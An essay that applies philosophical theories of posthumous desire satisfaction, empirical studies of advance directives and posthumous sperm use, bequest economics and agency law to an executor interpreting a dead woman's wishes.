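Harriet Baber defends the time-of-object view and accepts that the burial can be good for Mara when it happens, even though she no longer exists. Frugé, in *Value After Death*, also argues that a person can have well-being after dying. Aside from the problem that Mara no longer exists, Baber's view has an odd consequence for desires about the past. Heathwood imagines Fabienne, a recent baseball fan who comes to want the Los Angeles Dodgers to have won the 2018 World Series. They lost, so on Baber's view Fabienne was worse off in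 2018, before she cared about baseball.

The 2013 talk on Oxford Podcasts argues, against Baber and others, that past desires about the present should not count. By Friday, Mara's wish about the grave is one of those desires. If the conclusion holds for every past desire, her good is no longer a reason to bury her there. But it need not apply to her if such desires stop counting only because a living person has moved on to other concerns, as Brandt's son has.

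Eden Lin's later-time view handles Fabienne better, because she came to want the victory only after the game and the view places any harm at the time she has the desire. *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits* objects that Lin's view gives implausible answers about how much a fulfilled desire benefits someone. Lin's view also helps little with Mara's case. Its simple form places her benefit after her death. Heathwood notes that Lin also has a modified version on which people can benefit only while they exist, which rules out posthumous benefit.

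Duncan Purves defends the fusion view in *Desire satisfaction, death, and time* (2017). He thinks some benefits occur at a time with a gap in it, as a class that meets on Mondays and Fridays does. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, objects that the benefit would connect with what Mara cared about only if her desire were present at the whole combined time. Similarly, a person who enjoyed only the first half of a football match did not enjoy herself at the fusion of both halves.

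Concurrentists avoid these problems by requiring the desire and its fulfilment to occur together. Forrester, in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, also requires the person to be aware of the fulfilment. In judging benefit, concurrentism treats every desire as if it were conditional on its own persistence. Once Mara no longer has either wish, fulfilling her wish about the grave benefits her no more than fulfilling her wish to swim, even though she made only the wish to swim conditional.

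### Choo's argument and a possible reply

Choo also concludes that nothing after Mara's death can benefit her, but doesn't require the desire and its object to coincide in time. On Choo's view, people can benefit from fulfilled desires about the past. At fifty, Helen takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well at karaoke in her youth. If she did sing well, that is good for her now. But Gary, who longed to live in Japan at twenty-one, has lost all interest by the time his company sends him there at thirty, so the move does him no good.

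Choo considers the objection that Gary's desire was conditional on its own persistence, and replies with a dilemma. If all desires about the future are conditional in this way, they can't be satisfied once the person has lost them. If some are unconditional, we can suppose that Gary's was, and he still doesn't seem to benefit. Choo leans towards the second option, and gives the example of wanting to take care of his wife in old age whether or not he still wants to then.

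Gary's case has the same weakness as Brandt's when applied to the dead, since Gary went on to live without the desire. Choo's stronger argument rests on two principles: a person can't benefit at a time when she lacks the desire, and, as Choo takes from Lin, she can't benefit before all the conditions for the benefit have been met. The first rules out a benefit to Mara on Friday, and the second rules out one on any earlier day. Choo also denies that the benefit could be timeless, because both the wish and the burial have dates.

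Defenders of the time-of-desire view, such as Bruckner in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, have to give up the second principle. Choo reports that Bruckner compares the case to a shooting, which counts as a killing only if the victim dies, perhaps some time afterwards. Choo replies that an academic whose university will approve her tenure next month doesn't have tenure now. Both descriptions are natural, but neither shows whether a benefit is more like a killing or like tenure, so Mara's executor would be unwise to make her burial depend on the answer.

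### Promises and the power to release someone

Heathwood lists Partridge among those who think people can wrong the dead but not harm them. Luper is less willing to separate wronging from harming. He thinks that if nothing were good or bad for the dead, it would be hard to see how anyone could owe them anything, and he defends duties to them by arguing that some later events are good or bad for them. Promises are probably the best test of whether the dead can be wronged without being harmed.

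Suppose Mara had asked her executor to read her first chapter aloud at the village library in the spring, and he had promised to. She wanted the reading only because she looked forward to listening from the back row. Her death cancels that desire, so he can't fulfil it by reading without her. But his promise wasn't conditional on her being there. Most people would think he still had some reason to do the reading, if only because he had given his word.

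If she had lived and lost interest, she could have released him from the promise. Her death ended her desire, but it also removed the only person who could release him. He might reasonably decide that she would have done so, since the point was her own enjoyment, and that would weaken his reason to go. Whether she would have released him is a separate question from whether she had an open desire, and to answer it he has to consider the terms of the promise and what she would have said about them. A promise to drive her to the river that night, by contrast, clearly ended when she died.

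Promises also raise the problem of the missing subject, because Mara is no longer there to complain if the man who made her the promise stays at home. Pitcher's answer, as Hauskeller (2017) describes it, is that he would wrong the living Mara who accepted his promise, just as someone who slanders the dead wrongs the person who once had the reputation. Someone who rejects that answer could say instead that breaking promises to the dead damages a practice everyone relies on, but then he owes the duty to the living.

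### Her say over her own affairs

A person's authority over her own affairs supports a narrower set of wishes. Mara had the right to decide about her body, her papers and her money, but not about the river or her daughter's career. Working for something all his life doesn't give a person authority over it either. If Venice's council lets the city sink, the life of the man who tried to save it may have gone worse, but the council hasn't overruled him on anything that was his to decide.

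This ground differs from the Success Theory in many ordinary cases, though the two are easy to confuse because both apply mainly to wishes that are in some sense about oneself. If Mara had told her executor to throw away a box of old letters unread, she might have cared very little about it, and her life would hardly go worse if he kept them. He would still have a reason to do as she asked, because the letters were hers.

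Respecting her authority includes respecting the conditions she set. If she meant the monthly gift to last only while she earned a salary, her executor would go beyond her decision by continuing it from her estate. If she decided that the fund should have the money whatever happened to her, stopping the payments would go against that decision. The distinction between conditional and unconditional wishes therefore matters here too, even for someone who thinks neither choice can affect her well-being.

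Whether such authority survives death is disputable. Heathwood observes that anyone who thinks a person must exist to suffer harm may also think she must exist for her rights to be violated. Choo denies that the dead can benefit, and points to Dale Dorsey's proposal that our reasons to honor their wishes come from friendship. Dorsey notes that many wishes of the dead concern only the good of other people, yet seem to matter in the same way as the rest. Friendship would explain why Mara's executor might take trouble over the river for her sake, but not why an official who never met her should respect her wishes about her body.

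### The interest of the living

Living people have wishes about what will happen after they die, and they benefit from knowing that others will probably carry out those wishes. Mara could stop worrying about the grave once she trusted her friends to see to it. *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death* describes proposals that give relatives, or other members of the community, a duty to fulfil a dead person's interests. It says that these proposals fit well with a social contract view but don't show how anything could harm the dead.

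Whether or not people can be harmed after death, everyone has a reason to want executors to distinguish conditional desires from categorical ones. A person gains some security from knowing that her executor won't cancel her categorical wishes merely because she is no longer there to hold them. But if she asks for a swim if she feels like it, she gains no security from knowing that he would treat this as an instruction for after her death.

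But the argument is weak when nobody will find out. If Mara had told only her executor where she wanted to be buried, he could choose a cheaper cemetery without weakening anyone's confidence. Most people would still think he had let her down, which suggests that the interest of the living isn't the only reason for keeping her wishes.

### What the living may refuse

Even if a dead person's wish has a strong claim on the living, another person's need may outweigh it. *Ethics and metaphysics of cadaveric organ conscription for transplantation* discusses taking organs from the dead without their consent. It regards a corpse as a mere thing that nobody can harm or wrong, but notes that others oppose conscription by appealing to the interests of the dead. We can compare what is at stake without settling that disagreement. A patient who doesn't get a kidney may die, while the dead donor loses at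 most the fulfilment of a wish.

Aristotle thought that misfortunes after death affect a person much less than similar ones during her life, if they affect her at all. If he was right, Mara's executor has a reason to put her daughter's urgent needs before the river fund, to the extent that he can choose how to use the money. But promises and property rights don't obviously weaken in the same way. If Mara had promised the fund a fixed sum and it had hired a warden relying on her promise, the warden would be one of the living people whose needs the executor had to consider.

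### How long a claim lasts

On one argument, a claim based on Mara's own good has no force even on the day of the funeral. Parfit imagines waking in hospital, unsure whether he had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. He would prefer to have had the longer one, because it would be over. If the harm of frustrating Mara's wish belongs to the time when she was alive, perhaps her executor can disregard it as Parfit disregards yesterday's pain. Heathwood raises this possibility but gives reasons to resist it: other people may not be entitled to share the patient's preference, the preference is less obviously rational when the harm isn't felt, and past harms might still matter somewhat.

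Nothing in this argument implies that a claim fades gradually. People take less trouble over the wishes of someone who died three centuries ago, but the passage of time may not be the reason. Parfit makes a similar point about effects on future people, which economists often discount at a fixed rate per year. He thinks the rate stands in for other facts, such as uncertainty, and remarks that nobody would discount effects by some percentage for each yard of distance. For old wishes, the other facts might include lost evidence, changed circumstances and the deaths of everyone who was the person's friend or had made them a promise.

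These grounds last for different lengths of time. The executor's promise about the library binds nobody after he dies, unless someone has taken it over, and Mara's friends can act out of friendship only while they live. But if her good depends on what happens to the river, a dam built in three hundred years could still make her life go worse, even though nobody alive then would have any special reason to prevent it on her behalf. Her burial is simpler, since most of what she asked for would take her friends only an afternoon.

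## Finding out which condition a person attached

Mara's executor based many of his conclusions on guesses about the conditions she attached to her desires. He doesn't know, for example, whether she made her monthly gift to help the river or because she enjoyed giving, or whether she meant it to stop when her salary did. She never told anyone. Few people state such conditions, because their friends can usually ask if it ever matters.

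There are two ways to find out what someone has left unsaid. One is to ask her while she can still answer, as doctors ask patients who may lose the capacity to decide. The other is to infer what she wanted from choices that required her to give something up. Only the second is still possible with Mara, but research on the first shows how far an executor can trust the answers people leave behind.

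### How strictly patients want their instructions followed

An advance directive records which treatments a patient would want if she could no longer decide for herself. Many read like unconditional orders, such as "no dialysis" or "no ventilator." In 1992, Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway the patients would give a doctor and a relative to override that answer in the patient's best interests. Smith, Lo and Sudore (2013) report in *When Previously Expressed Wishes Conflict With Best Interests* that 39% would grant no leeway and 31% would grant complete leeway. Two patients could therefore sign the same refusal but differ on whether people they trust may override it.

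Researchers who worded the question differently found fewer people who wanted their instructions followed strictly. Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000), in *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, used interviews from five American teaching hospitals. Patients had said whether, if they lost capacity, they would want their own stated preference about resuscitation to be followed or their family and doctor to decide. Of 646 seriously ill patients, 78% preferred to leave the decision to family and doctor, as did 71% of 513 older patients. Hawkins, Ditto and colleagues (2005), in *Micromanaging Death*, interviewed 337 outpatients aged 65 or over and the relatives or friends who would decide for them. Very few patients wanted to list specific treatments and have doctors follow the list without exception. Most preferred to record their general values and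 goals, with or without specific treatments, and to leave some room for judgement.

People might give such answers only because they haven't thought hard about the subject. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, tested this with 503 people aged 50 or over near Ann Arbor, Michigan. Participants said whether they would want to join each of four imaginary dementia studies if they could no longer decide, and how much "freedom or leeway" they would give a close relative to go against that preference. Depending on the study, between 57% and 71% allowed some or complete leeway. The researchers then assigned 212 of the participants to a day of lectures and small-group discussion. Compared with a control group, these people became slightly more willing to grant leeway in three of the four scenarios, though the difference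 appeared both right after the session and a month later in only one. More thought didn't make people stricter, but only 29% of the eligible people the researchers contacted had agreed to take part, and those who declined may feel differently about handing over such decisions.

Whether a directive asks for something or refuses it is a poor guide to how strictly the patient meant it. Refusals were stricter than requests in the survey by Kim and colleagues, where 74% to 81% of those willing to join a study would let a relative keep them out of it, but only 36% to 43% of the unwilling would let a relative enrol them. Among the hospital patients whom Puchalski and colleagues studied, however, those who did not want resuscitation were more likely to leave the decision to others.

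Even a clear answer about leeway doesn't show which condition a patient attached to her directive. A woman who gives her daughter some leeway may mean that the directive applies only in the circumstances she had imagined, or that it applies unless following it would make her suffer. Or she may trust her daughter's judgement more than her own predictions, in which case she has attached no particular condition and has given her daughter the authority to decide.

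Smith and colleagues separate these possibilities by asking why the patient wanted what she wrote down. In one of their invented cases, Ms Stevens, who is 85 and has moderate dementia, seems to have broken her hip. Years ago she signed a directive asking for comfort care only and no transfer to hospital. Surgery might relieve her pain and let her go on walking in the nursing-home garden, which she enjoys. She wrote the directive after a friend with severe dementia had spent a week on a ventilator before dying, and she had never considered a broken hip. They think surgery may then respect her wishes better than following the directive literally would. If she had instead begged her daughter never to send her back to hospital, whatever happened, they think the doctor and daughter might choose hospice care.

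Their other patient, Mr Jones, is dying of lung cancer at 42. In his directive he asked for life-sustaining treatment even if he was terminally ill, but he wanted it for more time with his wife and young children, which a ventilator can no longer give him. If he had asked for it out of deep religious belief and had granted his wife no leeway, Smith and colleagues would lean towards continuing the treatment.

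A patient's reason for a preference can reveal a condition that she never stated. But a relative can sincerely misremember that reason in a way that suits her own wishes. Smith and colleagues therefore also ask how well the relative represents the patient's interests, and they want stronger grounds for departing from a directive when the patient never said how much leeway she would allow.

Writing the condition into a document may not make it clear enough to apply. *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units* describes a German study of 477 patients who died in the intensive care units of a university hospital in 2010 and 2011. Only 13% had directives. Clinicians disregarded half of these because they judged that the patients' health didn't meet the condition in the document. Researchers who later reviewed the records concluded that 89% of the patients with directives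 had met it. The reviewers knew that everyone in the study had died, which makes it easier to call an illness hopeless. Still, a gap that large suggests that the conditions were worded too loosely for doctors to apply at the bedside.

Readers may also add a condition that the patient did not intend. According to *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia*, Schoene-Seifert and colleagues showed people in Germany a directive refusing antibiotics and other treatment once the patient could no longer reliably recognise her family. A quarter were unwilling to follow it when the patient had pneumonia in late-stage dementia. When the directive added that it should hold even if the patient appeared content, the share who were unwilling fell to 16.3%. About a third of the reluctant readers had apparently assumed that the refusal would lapse if the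 patient seemed happy. The other two-thirds knew what she wanted and still would not do it, so they were disputing whether her wish bound them.

### Wanting a child and wanting to be a father

A man who says he wants children could mean several things. He may want to bring a child up, which he can't do if he is dead. He may want there to be a child of his in the world, which could still happen after he dies if somebody has stored his sperm. Or he may want his wife to have the child she hopes for, provided she still wants it as a widow. Clinics that freeze sperm often ask men what should happen to it if they die, and their records contain some of the best evidence about which of these desires men have.

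At two centres in the United States, most men who banked sperm consented to its use after their death. Pastuszak and colleagues (2013), in *Posthumous sperm utilization in men presenting for sperm banking*, reviewed the charts of 364 men who banked sperm at one institution between 2009 and 2011 and found that 85.9% had consented. Buller, Harnisch and colleagues (2023), in *Attitudes towards disposition of cryopreserved sperm in the event of death*, found almost the same rate, 84.9%, in the consent forms of 403 men at another fertility centre.

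Stein, Altman and colleagues found nearly the reverse in Israel in their 2024 paper, *Single men's attitudes towards posthumous use of their sperm*. They collected instructions from 452 single men storing sperm before treatment, such as chemotherapy, that could damage their fertility. Of these men, 87.8% wanted the clinic to destroy the sperm if they died, while 5.7% left it to a partner, 4.9% to their parents and 1.5% to a sibling.

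Relationship status explains only part of the difference. The men in the study by Buller and colleagues were all married or in a committed relationship and were trying to have a child with that partner. But Pastuszak and colleagues also studied single men who were banking sperm because of cancer, and 79.4% of them consented. The options the men were given may matter more. The Israeli men could name who would receive the sperm, and a single man of 27 may have nobody to name. The men studied by Buller and colleagues could choose only between transferring their sperm to their partner and discarding it, so a man who would have agreed only if his wife wanted a child, or only within two years of his death, could not say so.

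These are signed instructions about the men's own sperm, which makes them better evidence than opinions about an imaginary case. The Israeli men had gone to some trouble to protect their chance of becoming fathers, so few of them can have been indifferent to fatherhood, yet most did not want a child born after their death. Stein and colleagues conclude that nobody should presume that a single man who dies suddenly would have wanted one. It is just as unsafe to presume that a man who avoids fathering children during his life would not let his partner use his sperm after his death. Buller and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Blachman-Braun and colleagues in which 47% of men who stored sperm before a vasectomy chose to leave it to their partner if they died.

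The question of who would use the sperm has become urgent in Israel. After the attack of 7 October 2023, a new directive allowed the parents of dead soldiers, as well as their partners, to have sperm retrieved without a court order. Savitsky (2025), in *Reasons for opposition to posthumous reproduction and prior consent*, counts 236 applications by June 2025, 77% of them from parents. In early 2024 she surveyed 600 Jewish men aged 18 to 49. Of the 312 with a wife or steady partner, 49.4% favoured her using their sperm if they died unexpectedly and 36.5% opposed it. Of the 507 whose parents were alive, 38.3% favoured their parents using it and 47.3% opposed it. The rest of each group were undecided.

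The two groups overlapped but were not the same, so some of the gap may come from who was in each. Savitsky also worded the questions differently, asking men whether they would "want" their spouse to use the sperm but whether they would "agree" to their parents using it. Agreeing is usually easier than wanting, so using the same verb in both questions might have produced a wider gap. The men were volunteers, about a fifth of whom came through closed Facebook groups and most of the others after seeing or hearing about the survey in the media. Recruiting this way may have attracted people with strong opinions.

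The gap makes sense if many men want a child only as part of a life shared with a particular person. *Information and counselling on post-mortem reproduction* describes treatment after one partner's death as continuing a parental project the couple had already established. Parents in Israel who want a grandchild have to find a single woman willing to become the mother, and in most cases their son never met her. A few of Savitsky's respondents gave this as their reason for refusing.

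The other reasons her respondents gave are at least as useful as the totals, because they show that men who all answered "no" were objecting to different things:

- Of the men who opposed use by a partner, 37.7% thought it wrong to plan for a child to be born an orphan. For some of them, being alive to raise the child was probably part of what they wanted in wanting to be a father.
- Another 12.3% of this group already had children, so they may have had no remaining desire for their death to affect.
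- Of the men who opposed use by their parents, 24.2% said that parents have no right to interfere with their son's fertility. This is an objection about authority, and a man who makes it might still want descendants.
- In both groups, some objected because nobody had obtained the man's consent in advance: 11.4% of those who opposed use by a partner and 8.3% of those who opposed use by parents. Some of these men might have said yes if a doctor had asked them.

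The last of these conditions is common. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) describes a survey in which a significant majority of those who supported posthumous use thought it permissible only with prior informed consent. In another survey it describes, 70% of men and 58% of women would support their spouse's use of their sperm or eggs, but the researchers did not ask about prior consent. A doctor therefore can't use the second result to decide whether to go ahead when the dead person had never discussed it.

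*Perceptions Towards Post Mortem Sperm Retrieval in Israel General Population* (Segev, 2025) included a conditional answer, which most surveys don't. A polling company invited 3,644 Israeli adults, and 511 completed the questionnaire. Among single people, 18% were interested in posthumous reproduction, 42% were not, and 33% were interested "if my parents are interested". Among people who were married or in a steady relationship, 57% were interested outright and only 7% made it depend on their parents. If the only choices had been yes and no, a third of the single respondents would have had to pick an answer that misdescribed them.

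Segev's result is not easy to reconcile with the opposition to parents that Savitsky found. But a man can dislike the idea of his parents arranging a child for their own sake and still be willing to allow it if it would comfort them. Bokek-Cohen and Ravitsky (2019), in *Soldiers’ Preferences Regarding Sperm Preservation, Posthumous Reproduction*, also found that 212 Israeli soldiers' decisions about whether to agree were influenced much more by their parents' wishes than by a partner's.

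The newest figures come from a survey led by Savitsky, whose son died fighting on 7 October. Israel Hayom's *Nearly half of young Israeli men would preserve sperm, study finds* (2026) reports that 167 of 402 Jewish men aged 18 to 40 were willing to store sperm while young. Of these 167, 96% cited possible fertility problems later in life, 78% cited use by a partner after their death and 59% cited use by their parents. These percentages cover only men who were willing to store sperm, so they don't contradict her earlier finding that nearly half of men opposed use by their parents. Even among the willing, more men wanted to become a father while alive than wanted to have a child after death.

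Israeli policy has presumed that any man in a loving relationship would want his partner to carry his child after he died, according to Hashiloni-Dolev (2015) in *Posthumous Reproduction (PHR) in Israel*. Her 26 interviews with 13 young couples revealed major differences between that presumption and what the couples said they wanted. Thirteen couples are too few to show how often the presumption is wrong, but in Savitsky's larger sample it would have been wrong for more than a third of the men in relationships.

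### What a choice about insurance can reveal

Economists have tried to find out, without asking people, what they want to happen after their death. In 1965, Menahem Yaari analysed how someone who doesn't know when she will die would divide her money between her own spending and her heirs. In a simplified version with a single period, a woman has wealth of 100 and a 0.1 chance of dying before she can spend it. She will spend *c* if she lives, and her heirs will receive *w* if she dies. Her utility, a measure of how much she values an outcome, is ln *c* if she lives and *b* ln *w* if she dies. The logarithm means that each extra unit of money matters less to her than the one before. The number *b* measures how much she cares about what she leaves.

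She can also buy fairly priced insurance, on which the insurer breaks even on average. One unit payable only if she dies costs 0.1, and one unit payable only if she lives costs 0.9. Her problem is then as follows:

1. She wants to make 0.9 ln *c* + 0.1 *b* ln *w* as large as possible.
2. She can afford any combination for which 0.9*c* + 0.1*w* = 100.
3. A little more money spent on *c* raises her expected utility at the rate 1/*c*, and the same money spent on *w* raises it at the rate *b*/*w*. The chance of death cancels out, because the less likely a payment is, the cheaper it is to buy.
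4. If one rate were higher, she could do better by moving money towards it. At the best division the two are equal, so *w*/*c* = *b*.
5. Putting *w* = *bc* into the second line gives *c* = 100/(0.9 + 0.1*b*).

| *b* | Spends if she lives (*c*) | Leaves if she dies (*w*) | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111.1 | 0 | An annuity, using all her wealth |
| 0.5 | 105.3 | 52.6 | An annuity, using part of it |
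| 1 | 100 | 100 | Nothing |
| 2 | 90.9 | 181.8 | Life insurance |

An annuity pays her while she lives, in exchange for money she would otherwise leave behind. In the second row, she gives up 47.4 of what her heirs would have received and has 5.3 more to spend if she survives. This choice shows that she cares about what happens after her death, and how much. If *b* is zero, she wants money only if she will be alive to use it, and leaves her heirs nothing.

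Mara pays for her answer, which seems to make this an excellent way to discover an unstated condition. But even if the model is right, it doesn't show what she wanted the money to do. Her *b* could be the same whether she meant to help her daughter or to protect the river.

### Money left by accident and money promised for a purpose

The inference fails if the woman cannot or does not buy an annuity. She then has 100 to spend if she lives and leaves 100 if she dies, whatever the value of *b*. An observer who divided one figure by the other would conclude that *b* was 1, even if she cared nothing about her heirs.

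In practice few people buy annuities. *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks* (Lockwood 2018) puts the share among American retirees at about 5%. Retirees also have a strong reason, unrelated to heirs, to keep their money. More than half of Americans aged 50 will live in a nursing home at some point, and a year in one cost about $84,000 on average in 2010. Someone who dreads running out of money, or relying on Medicaid, the public programme for people with little wealth, may keep her savings until she dies, and her children then inherit money she was saving for her own care.

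Saving alone cannot distinguish this woman from one who wants her children to inherit. Lockwood therefore looked at both saving and whether people buy long-term care insurance, which only about 10% of people over 65 have. He fitted models of retirement to data on single Americans from a long-running survey of people over 50. In models where people care only about their own consumption, middle-class retirees have to be very cautious to save as much as they do. But if they were that cautious, far more of them would buy the insurance. No single level of caution explained both choices, but a model in which people also value leaving money when they die matched both well.

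Lockwood's explanation is that a person who values bequests loses less by saving for her own care, because if she never needs the care, the money goes to someone she wants to have it. The bequest is accidental in that she didn't save in order to leave it, but she still cares about it. This plausibly describes many parents, perhaps including Mara. The object of such a parent's desire is that her daughter has the money, and the condition is that the parent turns out not to need it herself.

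People also go without the insurance for other reasons. Some never plan for old age, and insurers would reject between 12% and 23% of 65-year-olds who applied. Lockwood replies that it is mostly people with little wealth who fail to plan, yet even among the rich it is hard to find a group in which more than 30% have the insurance. He also cites three other teams that combined data on saving with different evidence: people's stated plans for particular circumstances, their use of Medicaid, and their holdings of life insurance and annuities. All three concluded that bequest motives play an important part, which is reassuring, though their findings are about averages.

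*To Leave or Not to Leave* (Kopczuk and Lupton, 2007) allows the bequest motive to vary between people instead of assuming that parents have one and childless people don't. It estimates that roughly three-quarters of elderly single people have a bequest motive, and that the motive accounts for about half of the wealth such households will leave. An executor can't use this to work out how much of a particular woman's estate she meant to leave, but it gives him a reason not to treat a large balance as evidence of what she wanted for her heirs.

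A bequest can also be deliberate without expressing any wish about what happens after death. Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers argued in 1985 that some parents use the prospect of an inheritance to secure their children's attention. A widower might let his three children understand that the house will go to whichever of them looks after him best, and then leave it to the eldest, who came every Sunday. He may have wanted only company, which he got while he was alive, in which case nothing he wanted now depends on who lives in the house. Yet in Yaari's model he seems to have cared a great deal about what his heirs would receive.

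In support of their theory, Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers reported that adult children visited and telephoned more when their parents had more wealth to bequeath, at least in families with two or more children. An only child has less reason to fear being disinherited, since there is no obvious rival heir. But the pattern can't show what any one parent was thinking, and some children visit often because they are fond of their parents.

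This motive also complicates Lockwood's method. A parent who expects care from her children in exchange for an inheritance has a reason to keep her savings and go without care insurance, so her choices look the same as those of a parent who just wants her children to have the money. This difference in motive may not affect what the widower's executor does with the house, because a valid will and a promise to the eldest child can bind the executor even after the purpose behind them has ended. It matters more if the will is unclear, or if someone argues that the widower would have wanted the house to stay in the family for ever.

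### What an interviewer should ask

Someone who is still alive can say which of these descriptions fits her. If a friend had spent an evening with Mara in the month before she died, these questions would have settled most of what her executor has had to guess:

1. What exactly would have to happen for you to get what you want, and would it count if somebody else did it?
2. If you changed your mind next year, should anyone still do it? This is close to the question Parfit puts to himself about Venice.
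3. If you died without changing your mind, should they do it then?
4. If you were alive but could no longer understand the question, and seemed content with the opposite, what should they do?
5. Suppose you already had whatever else this might bring you. Would you still want it?
6. Does your answer depend on who would carry it out or who would benefit?
7. Who may depart from what you have said, and for what reasons?

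An interviewer would need to adapt the fifth question to each case. The interviewer could ask a retired woman how much she would still set aside for her son if somebody guaranteed to pay for all her care, to find out whether her savings are a precaution. The interviewer could ask the widower whether his eldest should have the promised house even if she had moved abroad and stopped visiting, to find out whether the promise is a means of getting attention. Mara's friend could have asked whether Mara would keep giving if the fund had all the money it could use. If Mara had said yes, the giving itself probably mattered to her. The sixth question would have separated many of the men who were willing to let a partner, but not their parents, use their sperm.

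Purely hypothetical questions tend to produce poor answers. In *Nurse-led advance care planning with older people who have end-stage kidney disease*, 17 patients could say broadly what they wanted, such as continuing dialysis or not being kept alive in a vegetative state, but many could not say what they would want in specific imagined circumstances. People with no personal stake may also answer too easily. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes toward posthumous assisted reproduction in China*, found that 79% of the general public approved of posthumous reproduction but only 55% of couples having fertility treatment did. The two groups also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap. An interviewer does better to begin with something the person has lived through. Ms Stevens, for example, could be asked what she would have wanted done differently when her friend died.

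The interviewer may also suggest the answer. A man whose only options are his partner and disposal will choose one of them, and a single woman who reads "if my parents are interested" on a screen may adopt a condition she had never thought of. It is therefore better to let people answer in their own words before offering options. The record should include the question as well as the answer, because "I'd agree to that" and "I want that" can look identical in a summary.

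The third warning sign is an answer that the person gave once and never revisited. I.M. Matters (2012), a publication for doctors, describes a study that interviewed patients repeatedly over two years about treatments such as ventilation. Nearly half gave inconsistent answers about what they wanted. Patients whose health declined were more likely to change their minds, but some in stable health did too, and having an advance directive made no difference. An answer from a single interview may therefore be a passing view. In Savitsky's 2024 survey, 78% of the men thought the army should ask reservists about posthumous use of their sperm before every period of service, which would at least give them regular chances to revise their answers.

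Mara's executor can't ask her any of these questions, but he can look for a time when one of the situations they describe actually arose. Suppose her bank statements show that she took six months' unpaid leave two years before her death and kept up the monthly gift throughout. Then she probably didn't think of the gift as a share of her salary, though she might still have given for the pleasure of giving. If he also finds that she had switched charities after learning that the previous one had stopped working on the river, he has good reason to think she wanted the money to protect the river, whether or not she was alive to send it.

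## Telling death from absence and incapacity, and what the law presumes

All the executor's conclusions so far assume that Mara is dead. Suppose instead that she had gone for a walk along the river and not come home, or that a stroke had left her alive but unable to follow a question about money. Her friend would have the same letters and bank statements, but he couldn't draw the same conclusions from them. He wouldn't be her executor either, since an executor's authority begins only when the person dies.

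### Dead, missing or unable to decide

Absence doesn't cancel a desire that assumes only that Mara will be alive. If she is living in Lisbon under another name, she may still want pain relief in her eighties, and she may be halfway through the last chapter of her book. Her friends have lost touch with her, but the conditions of these desires can still be met.

Her friends can't tell whether she still has the desires they remember. In Lisbon she might remarry and want a different grave, or come to think that the valley needs a dam. Her old letters become a less reliable guide to what she wants now with each year that passes. A dead woman can no longer change her mind, so a letter that was accurate on the day she died doesn't go out of date in this way.

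A woman who has had a stroke is alive, so her desires about her own later life still apply, and her friends can act on many of them. She may be unable to reconsider a complicated decision but able to say she would like to go outside.

| What Mara wanted | If she is dead | If she is missing | If she is alive but cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief in her eighties | Cancelled | Applies if she lives that long | Applies if she lives that long |
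| A swim that night | Cancelled | Depends on how she felt that night | Depends on how she feels, so ask her |
| To see her daughter graduate | Frustrated | Still possible | Still possible, if somebody takes her |
| To finish the book herself | Frustrated | Still possible | Frustrated, if she will not recover |
| Burial beside her husband | Beginning to apply | Not yet, and she may change her mind | Not yet |
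| The monthly gift, as help for the river | Open | Open, unless she has changed her mind | Open, unless she had already changed her mind |

The states can overlap. A man with dementia who wanders away from a care home is both missing and incapacitated, and a missing woman may already be dead. Her friend therefore has to compare the mistakes he might make. If he waits two years and she was already dead, the river fund gets its money late, whereas if he sells her house and she comes home, she finds strangers living in it. While he is unsure, he has good reason to prefer steps she could undo, though somebody still has to pay the mortgage.

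### What death ends and what it brings into force

Mara's bank was acting as her agent when it paid the river fund. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a standard summary of American common law, defines an agent as someone who acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Under the Restatement, the principal's death ends the agent's actual authority, but only once the agent has notice of the death. The bank would therefore have had authority to make a payment the next morning, before anyone had rung, but not after the call.

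Courts were once harsher on people who didn't know that the principal had died. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, a New York case of 1889, the court held that an act on behalf of a dead man was void even though the other party didn't know of his death. The judge wrote, "There can be no agent where there is no principal." The notice rule protects agents and the people who deal with them without knowing of a death. It isn't based on an assumption that the dead person would have wanted the transaction to go ahead.

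The older rule makes sense if agency depends on control. While Mara is alive, she can ring the bank and change the amount. After her death she can't correct the instruction, and creditors and heirs have claims on the money. This also explains the exception for a borrower who gives a lender the power to sell her car if she fails to repay. If the debt outlasts her, so does the power, because she granted it to protect the lender.

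So the executor can't infer what Mara wanted from the end of the bank's authority. She may have hoped that the fund would have her money for another thirty years. To give that wish legal effect after her death, she needed something like a will. Unlike an instruction to an agent, a will takes effect when she dies. Until then it disposes of nothing, and she can revoke it as long as she has capacity. A will therefore suits wishes that apply only if the person has died without changing her mind, though not everything in a will is binding. Funeral wishes in England and Wales, for example, are not.

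A principal's loss of capacity can end an agent's authority too. Under the American Law Institute's rule, the authority ends once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. The principal can prevent this by signing a durable power of attorney, a written power that lasts through incapacity. According to a comment in the Iowa Legislature's *Iowa Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a power under that Act is durable unless the document provides otherwise. This reverses the presumption, so that people who say nothing are taken to want the power to last. That is probably closer to what they want, since many sign such documents because they fear losing the ability to decide.

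The Utah Legislature's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2024) provides that even a durable power of attorney ends at death. While Mara is incapacitated, she is still alive and has bills to pay. After she dies, her executor takes over. If her attorney kept his power as well, the two could give conflicting orders about the same account, and he could give away something she had left to her daughter.

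### Managing a missing person's affairs

When a principal disappears, her agent may have no notice that she is dead but be unable to show that she is alive. Under the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 35 501*, a report that someone is "missing in action" isn't notice of death and doesn't revoke an agency. Solicitors Journal's *Missing, presumed*, published before English law provided for guardians of missing people, was more cautious, warning against using a power of attorney unless the person who granted it was known to be alive.

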